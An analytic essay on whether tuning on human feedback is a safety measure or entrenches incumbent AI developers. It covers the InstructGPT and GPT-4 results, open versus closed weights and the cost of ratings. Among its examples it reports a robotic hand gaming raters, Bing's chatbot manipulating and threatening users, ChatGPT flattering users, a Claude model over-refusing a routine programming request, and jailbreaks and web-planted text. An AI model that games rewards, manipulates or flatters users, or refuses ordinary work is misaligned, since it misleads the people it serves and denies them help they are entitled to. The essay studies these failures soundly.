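# Is reinforcement learning from human feedback a safety measure or a way of entrenching incumbent AI developers?

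## The two claims, and how tuning on human feedback works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for tuning a language model towards answers that people rate highly. Its modern form dates from 2017, when researchers used human judgements to teach programs to play Atari games. A team including several of the same people applied it to language models in 2019, and it became famous at the end of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and credited RLHF in the announcement. The leading chatbots have relied on it, or on closely related methods, ever since.

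Developers present RLHF partly as a safety measure, because it can teach a model to refuse requests for dangerous help. Critics say it also favours incumbents, the developers that already hold a large share of the market for advanced models. Entrenchment here means anything that makes an incumbent's position harder to challenge, whether or not anyone intended it.

### One harmful request, step by step

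A developer starts from a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. A base model may follow a question with more questions, as a web page might. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the recipe that OpenAI established in 2022 with InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor, for turning a base model into an assistant.

Suppose a user asks how to read a partner's text messages without the partner noticing. Answer A explains how to hide monitoring software on the partner's phone. Answer B declines, says that secret surveillance is a crime in many places, and offers to talk about the user's suspicion.

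The first step is supervised training. People write good answers to sample questions, about 10,000 of them in the InstructGPT recipe, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. The model now answers instead of rambling. But this training doesn't include bad answers to avoid, so suppose the model still writes answer A eight times in ten and answer B twice.

Next the developer collects preference data, which are records of which of two or more answers a rater judged better. These judgements are only relative. A rater shown two sets of spying instructions, one vague and one precise, might pick the vague one, and the record would have the same form as any other. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, object to this feature in work by the AI company Anthropic because the less harmful response can still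 be harmful. They also point out that Anthropic's early project mostly left its raters to decide what "harmful" meant.

No company can put a rater behind every training step, so the developer trains a reward model on the preference data to predict how raters would score an answer. It is usually a language model with its last layer changed, so that it produces a single number instead of a next word. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to request x. The standard formula for the probability that a rater prefers B to A is

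P(B preferred to A) = σ(r(x, B) − r(x, A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The formula takes the difference between the two scores and uses the logistic function σ to convert it to a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a three-point lead for B gives about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probability. Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices raters made, which here means raising B's score relative to A's.

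The reward model can then score requests that no rater saw. It may correctly give a low score to instructions for secretly tracking a partner's car, but it may also generalize badly. In 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 declined to explain how to "kill" the Python processes on a server, a routine way to stop a program. Lambert attributes such refusals more to the developers' data guidelines and deployment settings than to the method itself.

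In the last stage the model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The aim is to make this quantity as large as possible:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_start)

Here π is the model during tuning and π_start is the model before tuning. The first term is the average score of the model's answers, and the second is a penalty for drift. The KL divergence measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. It is zero when the two agree and large when the tuned model often gives answers that the starting model would hardly ever have given. The developer chooses β, which sets how heavily drift is penalised. If β is too low, the model can end up producing repetitive or nonsensical text that happens to score well.

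The best possible model multiplies each of the two answers' starting probabilities by e^(r/β) and rescales them to total one. When B is three points ahead and β = 1, B's probability rises from 20% to about 83%. With β = 0.5 it rises to 99%, and with β = 3 it rises only to about 40%, so the spying instructions remain the more likely reply.

The probability of answer A doesn't fall to zero in any of these cases. Real training only approximates the ideal solution, but the arithmetic shows that a refusal is a change in the odds between answers the model could already write. The objective doesn't reward erasing the knowledge behind answer A, and it has no term for safety. If the raters had preferred A, the same steps would have produced a model that helps with spying more often.

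### Where RLHF stands in 2026

RLHF is now one part of a longer process called post-training. Lambert divides this process into supervised examples, tuning on preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs the model's code. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million supervised examples, about a million preference pairs and some 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model mainly on checkable reasoning problems and used preference reward models in the final stage. By 2026, several developers were training sets of specialist models (nine for Kimi K3, more than ten for DeepSeek V4) and merging their skills through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

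The preference stage has also changed. Direct preference optimization tunes the model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and in many projects an AI now does some or all of the rating. RLHF-style tuning is a convenient name for all these methods. Safety tuning is the part that aims to reduce harmful outputs, for instance by teaching the model to refuse some requests, and it is a smaller part than the public debate suggests. Lambert says preference tuning is largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, and reports that the idea that post-training is mainly for safety has faded. A company would therefore pay for most of this work even if it had no interest in preventing harm.

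### The weaknesses known by 2023, and what changed

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) is the best-known catalogue of what can go wrong with RLHF. It sorts problems by the stage of the process at which they arise and by whether they are tractable or fundamental. Tractable problems can be solved by better practice within RLHF, while fundamental ones require a method that would no longer be RLHF.

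Raters disagree, tire and miss things. In three early projects, agreement among raters or between raters and researchers ranged from 63% to 77%. In another study, people who checked a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Casper and colleagues class these failings as a fundamental problem, along with their consequence, which is that the model earns reward for answers that look right to a person, whether or not they are right. For example, raters used flat images to judge a robotic hand's attempts to grasp an object. The hand learned to move into their line of sight to the object, because on the screen this looked the same as reaching for it.

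The reward model adds errors of its own. A single score cannot represent a society whose members want different things, and the usual practice is to treat disagreement as noise, so the majority's preferences prevail. Hard optimization against an imperfect score also tends to raise the score while results on the real goal get worse. Users kept finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around the tuned model's refusals. Casper and colleagues note that access through a company's service is enough for many such attacks, and that access to the weights, the numbers that make up the model, allows stronger ones. They thought RLHF seemed to improve average behaviour but found its effect on the worst case unclear. They advised treating it as one of several layers of protection with different weak points.

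Some of this is now out of date. Verifiable rewards avoid relying on fallible raters wherever a program can check the result. That helps little with safety tuning, since no program can check whether an answer about a partner's phone is harmful. Casper and colleagues called the viability of AI feedback uncertain, but it has become a default in published work. Lambert reports, however, that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Over-refusal has become less prominent. Developers have also added layers of protection, and chat services now commonly run separate filters on requests and answers. Those filters are outside the model, so whoever operates the model decides whether to run them.

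Other items on the list have hardly changed. Lambert still calls over-optimization of the reward model unavoidable. *Position* (2025), which argues that the trade-offs in RLHF have a mathematical root, contrasts the roughly one thousand raters behind a typical system with the hundreds of millions of people who use it. It also cites a proof that a single reward cannot capture preferences that fall into distinct groups. Secrecy has persisted too. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick complained in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) that there were hardly any open reward models or descriptions of how to train them. Open reward models are now easy to find, but Lambert says that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

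### The safety claim

The modest form of the safety claim is that a model gives fewer harmful answers with safety tuning than without it. Liu (2023) made an early case for this in *Perspectives on the Social Impacts of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, arguing that RLHF promised more truthful and less toxic output with little loss of performance. Few people dispute the modest claim. Even Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues, who are among the method's harsher critics, accept that RLHF helps to limit undesirable outputs.

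They reject the ambitious form of the safety claim, that RLHF makes AI systems safe or gives them human values. They argue that values vary too much between people and situations for any tuning technique to settle them, and that safety depends on how and where people use a system as well as on the model inside it. The catalogue of weaknesses supports their argument, and defending RLHF doesn't require the ambitious form. The version that matters for policy lies between the modest and ambitious forms. On this version, safety tuning reduces the harm that people actually do or suffer with a model, even after counting the users who try hard to get around it. A low rate of harmful answers to ordinary test questions is evidence for the modest form but only weak evidence for this intermediate one.

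### The entrenchment claim

Critics who speak of entrenchment often run together three mechanisms that need different evidence.

The cost of feedback is one barrier to entry, meaning a cost or restriction that keeps a new competitor out or weakens it. Liu noted in 2023 that rich laboratories such as OpenAI and DeepMind could spend enormous sums on datasets for RLHF, while smaller organizations could not. Lambert also describes data vendors who give priority to customers with large budgets or influential brands, so a newcomer may have to wait. But Liu also said that RLHF lets smaller models reach results that otherwise take larger ones, which would help poorer developers. The barrier is also lower if AI ratings are good enough to replace human ones. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite an estimate that AI ratings cost a tenth as much, and Lambert's figures for 2026 imply less than a hundredth.

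Another mechanism runs through the choice between closed and open release. Users reach a closed model only through its developer's service or a licensed host, and never hold the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and modify it. Liu saw the dilemma: open release makes harmful uses difficult to check, and closed access shuts some groups out. Spelled out, the argument that leads from removable safeguards to entrenchment goes like this:

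1. Safety tuning makes a model less likely to help with harmful requests. (Empirical.)
2. Anyone who holds the weights can undo that tuning for a small fraction of what the model cost to train. (Empirical.)
3. The developer of a closed model can keep its safeguards in place, and can detect and cut off abusers. (Empirical.)
4. A capable model without safeguards carries a large marginal risk, meaning harm beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. (Empirical.)
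5. Where the marginal risk is large enough to outweigh the benefits of open release, developers should withhold the weights, or governments should make them do so. (A value judgement.)
6. Therefore the most capable models should stay closed. (Follows from 1 to 5, if the risk in 4 does outweigh the benefits.)
7. Open-weight models are an important source of competition for incumbents. (Empirical.)
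8. Therefore, if developers and governments act on 6, incumbents become harder to challenge. (Follows from 6 and 7.)

Premise 1 is the modest safety claim. If it is false, removing a model's safeguards changes little, and the case for closure loses its basis. Incumbents could still benefit, because people can act on a mistaken argument. Premise 3 is true only to a degree, since jailbreaks work on closed models too. The argument depends most on premise 4. In public debate, people tend to move straight from "the safeguards come off" to "the release is dangerous", but that step is invalid without some estimate of what the stripped model adds to existing search engines, textbooks and earlier models. Premise 7 is an economic claim, and safety research has no bearing on it. Newcomers can also compete by selling closed models of their own, so closure alone does not keep them out of the market.

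The remaining mechanism is rules built around incumbents' practice. Casper and colleagues propose that companies using RLHF in high-stakes systems disclose, to the public or to auditors, how they selected and trained their raters, how they modelled disagreement, and what their internal and external tests found. They also mention a stricter option, banning deployment until a system meets critical standards, modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of trials for new medicines. The disclosure questions are sensible, but a large laboratory with hired raters and a testing team already has the answers on file. For a group of five people who tuned a downloaded model on another model's ratings, some of the questions do not apply and the rest could take months to answer. Rules can therefore favour incumbents even without regulatory capture, in which firms use their influence to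 obtain rules that serve them at the public's expense. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues raise a related worry, that policymakers who adopt the term "frontier model" help to normalize flawed products and make them seem safe.

### Why both claims can be true

The safety claim is about how a model with safety tuning differs from the same model without it. The entrenchment claim is about how the current market differs from one in which feedback was cheap, weights were open or the rules were different. These are separate questions, so evidence for one claim is not evidence against the other. For example, a disclosure rule could both prevent injuries and drive small developers out of the market.

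People's motives are weak evidence of whether their decisions entrench incumbents or protect the public. An engineer buys expensive ratings because they reduce harmful answers. A security team advises against publishing the weights because it has seen safeguards removed. An official who needs a standard quickly copies the best-documented procedure available, which is a large company's. All of them may be acting in good faith, but each decision leaves a new competitor worse off. Conversely, strict rules that a company backs out of self-interest may still protect people.

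The two claims do lead to different expectations about particular events, and a case is most informative where one of those expectations could fail.

| Case | What the safety claim predicts | What the entrenchment claim predicts |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT and ChatGPT, 2022 | Fewer harmful outputs than before tuning | Tuning that also makes the product sell, and so widens its developer's lead |
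| The price of feedback | Better feedback yields safer models | Developers without large budgets stay behind |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made ChatGPT flatter its users | User approval is a fair guide to user welfare, or other checks catch the gap | Ratings from a huge user base give incumbents an advantage, whatever they do for safety |
| Tests of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight release, and of Chinese models | Safeguards hold after publication, or their removal adds measurable harm | Calls for closure continue even where the added harm is small |
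| Laws and official reports | Duties follow the size of the risk | Duties follow what large firms already do, and weigh most on small ones |
| The 2026 dispute over the open-weight model Kimi K3 | Proposals for restriction name a specific added danger | Proposals for restriction would chiefly shield closed developers from a cheaper rival |
| The market record | Buyers who choose closed models get safer behaviour | Closed models keep their share through costly feedback, restricted weights or rules, more than through quality |

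## InstructGPT and ChatGPT: one method made models less toxic and easier to sell

GPT-3, the base model that OpenAI began selling access to in 2020, could continue almost any text but often failed to do what people asked. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to fix this and called the result InstructGPT. They measured both how harmful the models' outputs were and how much people liked them, so their experiment is relevant to both the safety claim and the entrenchment claim.

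### Forty raters and a list of customers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and used a test to screen them for their ability to spot potentially harmful text. Most spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. They wrote the sample answers for the supervised stage and ranked the models' answers to about 33,000 prompts for the reward model. A contractor ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which yielded six to 36 pairwise comparisons, so the preference data held between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons.

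Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's own customers, who had typed them into a test page that carried a notice about training. A newcomer had no such customers, and one experiment suggests how much their prompts helped. Ouyang and colleagues also tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with instructions. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the FLAN version 78% of the time and to those of the T0 version 79% of the time. The public collections lean towards tasks that a program can grade, such as classification, while about 57% of the customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. The comparison favoured InstructGPT because the test prompts came from the same customer base as the training prompts, but that customer base was also the market OpenAI was selling to.

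The team tuned models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. In the best-known result, raters preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT to those of the full GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3, which was the same size, 85% of the time, or 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully chosen prompt. A second group of raters, who had produced none of the training data, had much the same preferences.

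Training InstructGPT took little computing compared with pretraining GPT-3, which had used 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a day's work at 10^15 operations per second). For the largest model, the supervised stage used 4.9 and the reinforcement learning stage 60, together less than 2% of the pretraining figure. This leaves out wages and experimental runs, but Ouyang and colleagues say that the total including them was a fraction of what GPT-3 had cost. In 2022, then, RLHF was a small extra expense for a company that already had a large base model and users to supply prompts. For other companies, the lack of a model and users was a bigger obstacle than the expense of paying raters.

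### The safety results were much weaker

InstructGPT made fewer things up than GPT-3. On tasks that should be answered only from a supplied text, it invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common falsehoods, Ouyang and colleagues report that it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often. However, they call the gain "small but significant" where people graded the answers, and the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

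OpenAI tested toxicity by having the models continue text openings that tend to draw abusive continuations. When both models were instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared, and when asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. Tuning had made the model better at following instructions, so whether it reduced harm depended on what users asked for. Two tests of social bias showed no improvement, and the model scored as more biased when instructed to be respectful.

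In the same results, however, the least toxic model was the one given only supervised training. Raters also liked it least, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that its answers may have been very short or degenerate. On this test, then, the reinforcement learning stage made the model more popular with raters but also somewhat more toxic.

This is less surprising given the raters' instructions. During training, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request was potentially harmful. They put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. OpenAI did not train the model to refuse, leaving that for later work. It initially asked raters to mark answers as "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how someone would use the text. It kept narrower labels, such as violent content or encouragement of self-harm,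 but these came up too rarely on customers' prompts to show a significant difference between models.

InstructGPT therefore had little safety tuning. Its results support the modest safety claim about invented facts, but they support the claim about toxicity only when the prompt asks for respectful output.

By the time it released GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI was training refusals directly, as the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains. Ordinary RLHF had left the model too willing to help with some crimes and too cautious about some innocent questions, partly because vague instructions to raters can produce both faults. So OpenAI wrote rubrics and used GPT-4 to apply them. If a prompt asked for a bomb recipe, GPT-4 sorted the answer into categories such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal or disallowed content, and that classification determined an extra reward during RLHF.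 For safe prompts, the reward went to answers that did not refuse. An early version of GPT-4 would not tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes, while the later version warned about smoking and then suggested duty-free shops.

In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, and that it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on the text openings used to test InstructGPT, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. These improvements are large, but GPT-3.5 was also an RLHF model and had a different base, so the figures don't isolate the effect of safety tuning. Raters also preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of 5,214 prompts from real users, but OpenAI had first removed every prompt with disallowed or sensitive content. These results therefore don't show how much safety tuning reduces harmful answers in ordinary use, especially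 for the models of 2026. Measuring that would require running the same model with and without safety tuning on an unfiltered sample of conversations and counting the harmful answers.

### Did RLHF make ChatGPT a success?

OpenAI released ChatGPT free online on 30 November 2022. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), its training differed from InstructGPT's in the data. People wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the AI, and OpenAI combined these with the InstructGPT examples.

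Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, people who worry about dangerous AI were arguing over whether RLHF deserved credit or blame for it. Paul Christiano had worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 and later led the team that applied it to language models. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he answered critics who thought this work had done more harm than good because it made AI more useful and profitable, which drew in money that hastened dangerous capabilities. Their complaint was about the speed of AI development rather than the power of incumbents, but both it and the entrenchment claim depend on how much RLHF was worth commercially.

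Christiano thought RLHF had made little commercial difference. He wrote that imitation learning, meaning supervised training on good examples, worked nearly as well, and that other tricks could fix the obvious problems. He also thought that other people would have built RLHF anyway once it mattered for business. He argued that researchers needed to get the basic method working before they could study its failures or build anything better on it, but he never claimed that progress on RLHF was automatically progress on safety.

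Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT. As Habryka saw it, RLHF was roughly the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, was equivalent to about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, and he attributed most of that to RLHF. Nor did he think it was bound to happen. GPT-3 had been out for a year and a half, he said, and no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF pipeline, leaving aside Anthropic, whose staff came largely from OpenAI. (The gap was actually nearly two and a half years, which helps his argument.)

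Christiano replied that ChatGPT also had a better base model than GPT-3, and that other things mattered more than RLHF. OpenAI had trained it to talk with ordinary people, made it easy to access, and released it to a public that hadn't noticed how good language models already were. He thought the public would have noticed soon anyway, probably with GPT-4.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the $10 billion once they clarified what total they were comparing it with. Habryka was counting all investment in AI in 2023, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his figure meant an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that. Christiano guessed that holding ChatGPT back would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka's guess was closer to eight to sixteen. All of these figures are at best informed guesses. The two still disagreed about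 how much of the effect was due to RLHF, a question on which there is some evidence.

Christiano pointed to two OpenAI models from 2022. The company trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs that human reviewers had rated highest, and trained text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. He had seen only modest differences between them. One commenter, who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for a year, agreed that the big step was from the base model to 002. Another had found 002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT plainly better. OpenAI may have made other changes to 003, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. More importantly here, 002 also depended on human ratings, so even if the two models were nearly equal, that would show only that reinforcement learning added little, not how much human feedback contributed. A rival who used Christiano's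 cheaper method would still have had to pay raters.

InstructGPT offers a cleaner comparison that supports Habryka. Ouyang and colleagues' raters preferred the model trained with reinforcement learning to the one with only supervised training about 73% of the time. That's a real difference in what people like, but nobody knows how many customers it brought in.

### Galactica and Bing

In November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Meta put a public demonstration of Galactica online. Galactica was a language model for science, trained mainly on papers and reference works, without RLHF. Users soon got it to produce confident scientific nonsense, and Meta took the demonstration down within three days. This shows that a fluent model without RLHF could be a public embarrassment. But ChatGPT also made things up, and people forgave it. Meta had presented Galactica as a tool for scientists,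 who had good reason to be strict about invented facts. Meta also hadn't tuned Galactica on a large body of good dialogues, so its failure is little evidence of whether Christiano's supervised alternative would have worked.

The chatbot Microsoft added to Bing in February 2023, known by its codename, Sydney, is a better test. A column in Communications of the ACM described it declaring love to users, urging people to divorce and resorting to blackmail. The columnist was puzzled because Bing and ChatGPT were supposed to be closely related. The post *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* collected examples and called them definitely worse than the ChatGPT jailbreaks its author had seen.

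Microsoft probably did not use RLHF when it prepared the model behind Bing, though this is an inference. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) reports that Microsoft and OpenAI jointly announced that Bing was running on GPT-4. The pseudonymous writer Gwern had already guessed this, and had also guessed that Microsoft, in a hurry, had given an early copy of the model some supervised training on dialogues and skipped RLHF. Microsoft's public account of its preparations mentioned fine-tuning, simulated hostile conversations and automatic classifiers, but not RLHF. The press later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the model needed more training.

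Habryka took Bing as evidence for his side, because a company had used the next best technology and the result was, in his words, "economically unviable". Other commenters under Christiano's post raised two difficulties. Bing often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, neither of which used RLHF, did not. That suggests Microsoft had done its supervised training badly. Bing could also read live search results, so users could plant text on the web for it to find and react to, which ChatGPT's design did not allow. "Unviable" was too strong, since Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations and kept the service running.

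A third commenter guessed that supervised training and RLHF differ only modestly in producing good answers but differ more in avoiding bad ones, and that avoiding bad answers decides whether a company can release a product. This fits the evidence better than either of the original positions. It would explain why Christiano saw little difference on ordinary tasks while Microsoft fared worse with a stronger model than ChatGPT's. It also fits OpenAI's finding that RLHF left GPT-4's average scores on multiple-choice exam questions unchanged. RLHF made the model safer to release without making it more knowledgeable, and that added safety is worth a lot of money to a company with a reputation to lose.

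It is less clear whether this entrenched anyone. Habryka thought most of the $10 billion went into Google's internal budgets and the wider industry, rather than to OpenAI. One of his main worries was that ChatGPT would increase the number of companies in the race, in which case its success would not have secured OpenAI's position. But the competitors he had in mind were Google and Microsoft, and another commenter observed that firms of that size have an incentive to support regulation that they can afford and smaller rivals cannot.

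### Alignment as product development

The researcher Jessica Dai turned the overlap between safety and sales into a general criticism in The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment*. By alignment she means research on making AI systems act on human values or intentions. Dai accepts that most people at OpenAI and Anthropic are sincere, but she argues that both companies have to build things that sell, and that this need shapes which research gets done. She compares RLHF to the focus groups that companies used to design products long before chatbots existed. The values that both companies adopted, "helpfulness, harmlessness, and honesty", are reasonable for a chatbot. Averaging people's views of those values is easier than dealing with serious disagreement or specifying values that would prevent a catastrophe.

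Dai also argues that the method changes how a chatbot sounds more than what the underlying model has learned. She asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M. One named her "Mei Ling" and the other "Mei Chen". Neither used a slur, but both repeated the stereotype of a shy, studious and diligent Asian student.

Dai does not want the companies to stop this work, and she allows that it may help with concrete harms. Her main evidence is that it is "a bit too coincidental" that the leading research directions suit product development so well. This is weak evidence, because the same method can make models safer and easier to sell. The InstructGPT results support her case better than the coincidence does. The model improved most where a paying customer would notice, in following instructions and not inventing facts, and it did not improve on bias, which most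 customers would never measure. One experiment with two imperfect bias tests can't establish a pattern, but these results are what she would predict.

The natural reply is that a product people can safely use is itself a safety gain. Ouyang and colleagues come close to this argument when they discuss the "alignment tax", the performance a model loses through tuning. RLHF at first lowered InstructGPT's scores on several tests of reading and translation, and the team recovered most of the loss by mixing some ordinary text prediction into the tuning. They point out that developers may not adopt a safety method with a high tax. By the same reasoning, developers will widely adopt a safety method that customers like, and may never release a better one if customers hate it.

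This reply works well for harms that users want to avoid. Nobody wants a search engine that threatens them, so Microsoft had both commercial and ethical reasons to fix that fault. Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Seth Lazar have similarly argued that such tuning protects against accidental harm but not deliberate misuse. The reply is weaker when the user wants the harmful answer or when the victim is someone else, such as a partner whose messages the user wants to read. Then the company has to disappoint a customer. OpenAI did this when it trained GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests, although avoiding a scandal also protects sales. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that the two aims can also diverge when a business customer wants a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want.

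### Why OpenAI kept its models closed

OpenAI began withholding models before they had any safety tuning that users could remove. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it declined to release the full GPT-2, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters, citing misuse such as misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam. It gave no commercial reason. It published a much smaller version, admitted that other researchers could reproduce the work, and hoped to gain time for a discussion of publication norms. It later released larger versions in stages.

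With GPT-3 money came into it. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering the model through an API, a service that lets customers' programs send requests to a model on OpenAI's machines, instead of publishing the weights:

- Selling access would help to pay for research, safety work and policy work.
- The models were so expensive to run that few organizations other than large companies could have used the weights.
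- OpenAI could cut off harmful uses, whereas nobody can withdraw published weights.

The first reason is commercial, the second is about access, and the third is about safety. The second complicates the entrenchment claim. In 2020 a small firm gained more from renting GPT-3 by the request than it would have from a copy of the model it could not afford to run, but renting also made it dependent on OpenAI's prices and rules.

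OpenAI withheld GPT-4's weights and, in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, gave no further details of the model's size, hardware, computing, data or training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, said of the company's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong", and Fortune (2023) quoted him as arguing from how potent AI would eventually become. The company didn't say which reason applied to which omission, and the two don't apply equally to all of them. The risk of misuse is a straightforward argument for withholding weights, but it is much harder to see why safety requires secrecy about how a company collected and used its ratings. An attacker might find gaps in the instructions to raters, but outside researchers need the same information to check the safety claim, and a competitor would need it to catch up.

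The InstructGPT team had seen the problem a year earlier, writing that offering a model through an API lets the provider monitor use and cut off abusers but may lead to "reduced transparency and increased centralization of power".

OpenAI (2024) gave its fullest defence in a submission to the US government's inquiry into open weights. It described working with Microsoft to find and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, those hackers could have run the models on their own hardware and OpenAI would never have seen them. This is good evidence that the developer of a closed model can detect and cut off abusers, which is the third premise of the argument that models should be closed because their safeguards can be removed.

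In the same submission, OpenAI undercut the fourth premise, that a capable model without safeguards carries a large marginal risk. It had found in its own study that GPT-4 posed no significant marginal risk in creating biological threats. It acknowledged that malicious users can often remove the safeguards around an open-weight model, but said this had "limited consequences" for now, because even its most capable models were not especially risky. On OpenAI's own assessment, the danger of catastrophe did not justify keeping GPT-4 closed in March 2024. The remaining reasons for keeping it closed were revenue and lesser kinds of misuse, such as the hackers'.

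In March 2025 OpenAI published a new account of its approach to safety. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, accused it of "rewriting history" about GPT-2. He thought the new account leaned towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Two months earlier Sam Altman, the chief executive, had conceded that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open-sourcing its technology, while admitting that the Chinese company DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead (Fortune, 2025).

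## The price of human feedback: from bought ratings to open recipes

In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Nathan Lambert predicted trouble for anyone who wanted to build an open version of it. Lambert, who then worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, reported in the Interconnects newsletter post *Closed-API vs Open-source continues* that companies were paying the data vendor Surge AI between $100,000 and $1 million for a dataset of human feedback on a particular task. He doubted that many of them would share anything so expensive. He also passed on a rumour that OpenAI had spent more than $10 million on data. Open projects such as the image generator Stable Diffusion had succeeded with material that anyone could collect from the web, but they could not collect companies' private ratings that way.

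OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft let it run ChatGPT cheaply enough to collect an enormous number of user conversations. Lambert also worried that closing this data gap could become an "existential question" for open alternatives, but he still expected an open equivalent of ChatGPT within six months.

That last prediction partly came true. By April 2023 there were several open chatbots, including Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala, most of them built on Meta's LLaMA base model. Lambert recalls in his textbook that people judged them almost entirely by feel. In May 2023 he published *Unfortunately, OpenAI and Google have moats* in Interconnects, replying to a leaked Google memo that had argued open models would soon erase the company's lead. He pointed out that the new chatbots had learned mostly from the outputs of ChatGPT and GPT-4. His rule of thumb was that proper RLHF took at least 10,000 written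 answers and 100,000 comparisons, on prompts like those that real users type. He guessed that OpenAI and Google might each receive 100,000 prompts a day. By a generous estimate, only about half the prompts in one public collection of ChatGPT conversations were useful.

For about a year, events largely fit the entrenchment claim. Many developers convinced themselves that supervised training was enough. Lambert says this belief lasted longest among open groups, which could not afford data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million, and that the companies that adopted RLHF early came out ahead.

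### What Meta bought for Llama 2

Meta could afford the ratings. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the company collected 1,418,091 human comparisons for the open-weight model family it released in July 2023. The seven public datasets Meta used for reference held about 1.5 million comparisons, but more than a million of those came from the Stack Exchange question sites. Meta's collection was three times the size of the rest combined, and its conversations were longer.

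Meta also had to keep collecting new ratings, because a reward model loses accuracy when the model in training starts to write answers unlike those the reward model learned from. It collected comparisons in weekly batches, 14 by Lambert's count, and used its latest chat models to write the answers. A newcomer who acquired an old set of ratings would not have comparisons of its own model's latest answers. Meta's reward models were still improving with more data when the collection ended.

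However, Llama 2 is evidence against the part of Lambert's forecast about users. Meta owns some of the world's largest social networks, yet it put no user data into its supervised examples, and its hired raters wrote the prompts for the comparisons. A company without a popular chatbot could therefore buy prompts along with ratings. Meta published the tuned weights, though not the ratings, so other developers could start from a model already trained on a million judgements.

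It is harder to say how much safety this very large budget bought. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Raters chose a safe answer over an unsafe one in only 18% of the safety comparisons. Both answers were safe in 47% and both were unsafe in 35%, so in about a third of the safety data the "better" answer was still unsafe. During reinforcement learning, Meta used the safety score instead of the helpfulness score whenever the safety score fell below a threshold. This filter was useful but missed many unsafe answers. On Meta's own test set, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all the unsafe ones.

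One of Meta's tests suggested a cheaper approach. Meta asked GPT-4 to pick the better of two answers, with no special training for the job. GPT-4 agreed with Meta's raters on 58.6% of the helpfulness comparisons, while Meta's own helpfulness model, trained on ratings from the same source, agreed on 63.2%. Guessing would score 50%. Human raters often disagree on close calls, which limited even the expensive model's score.

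### Replacing the rater

Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method that uses such machine judgements, in December 2022, the same month as Lambert's forecast. People write a list of principles, the constitution, and a language model applies them.

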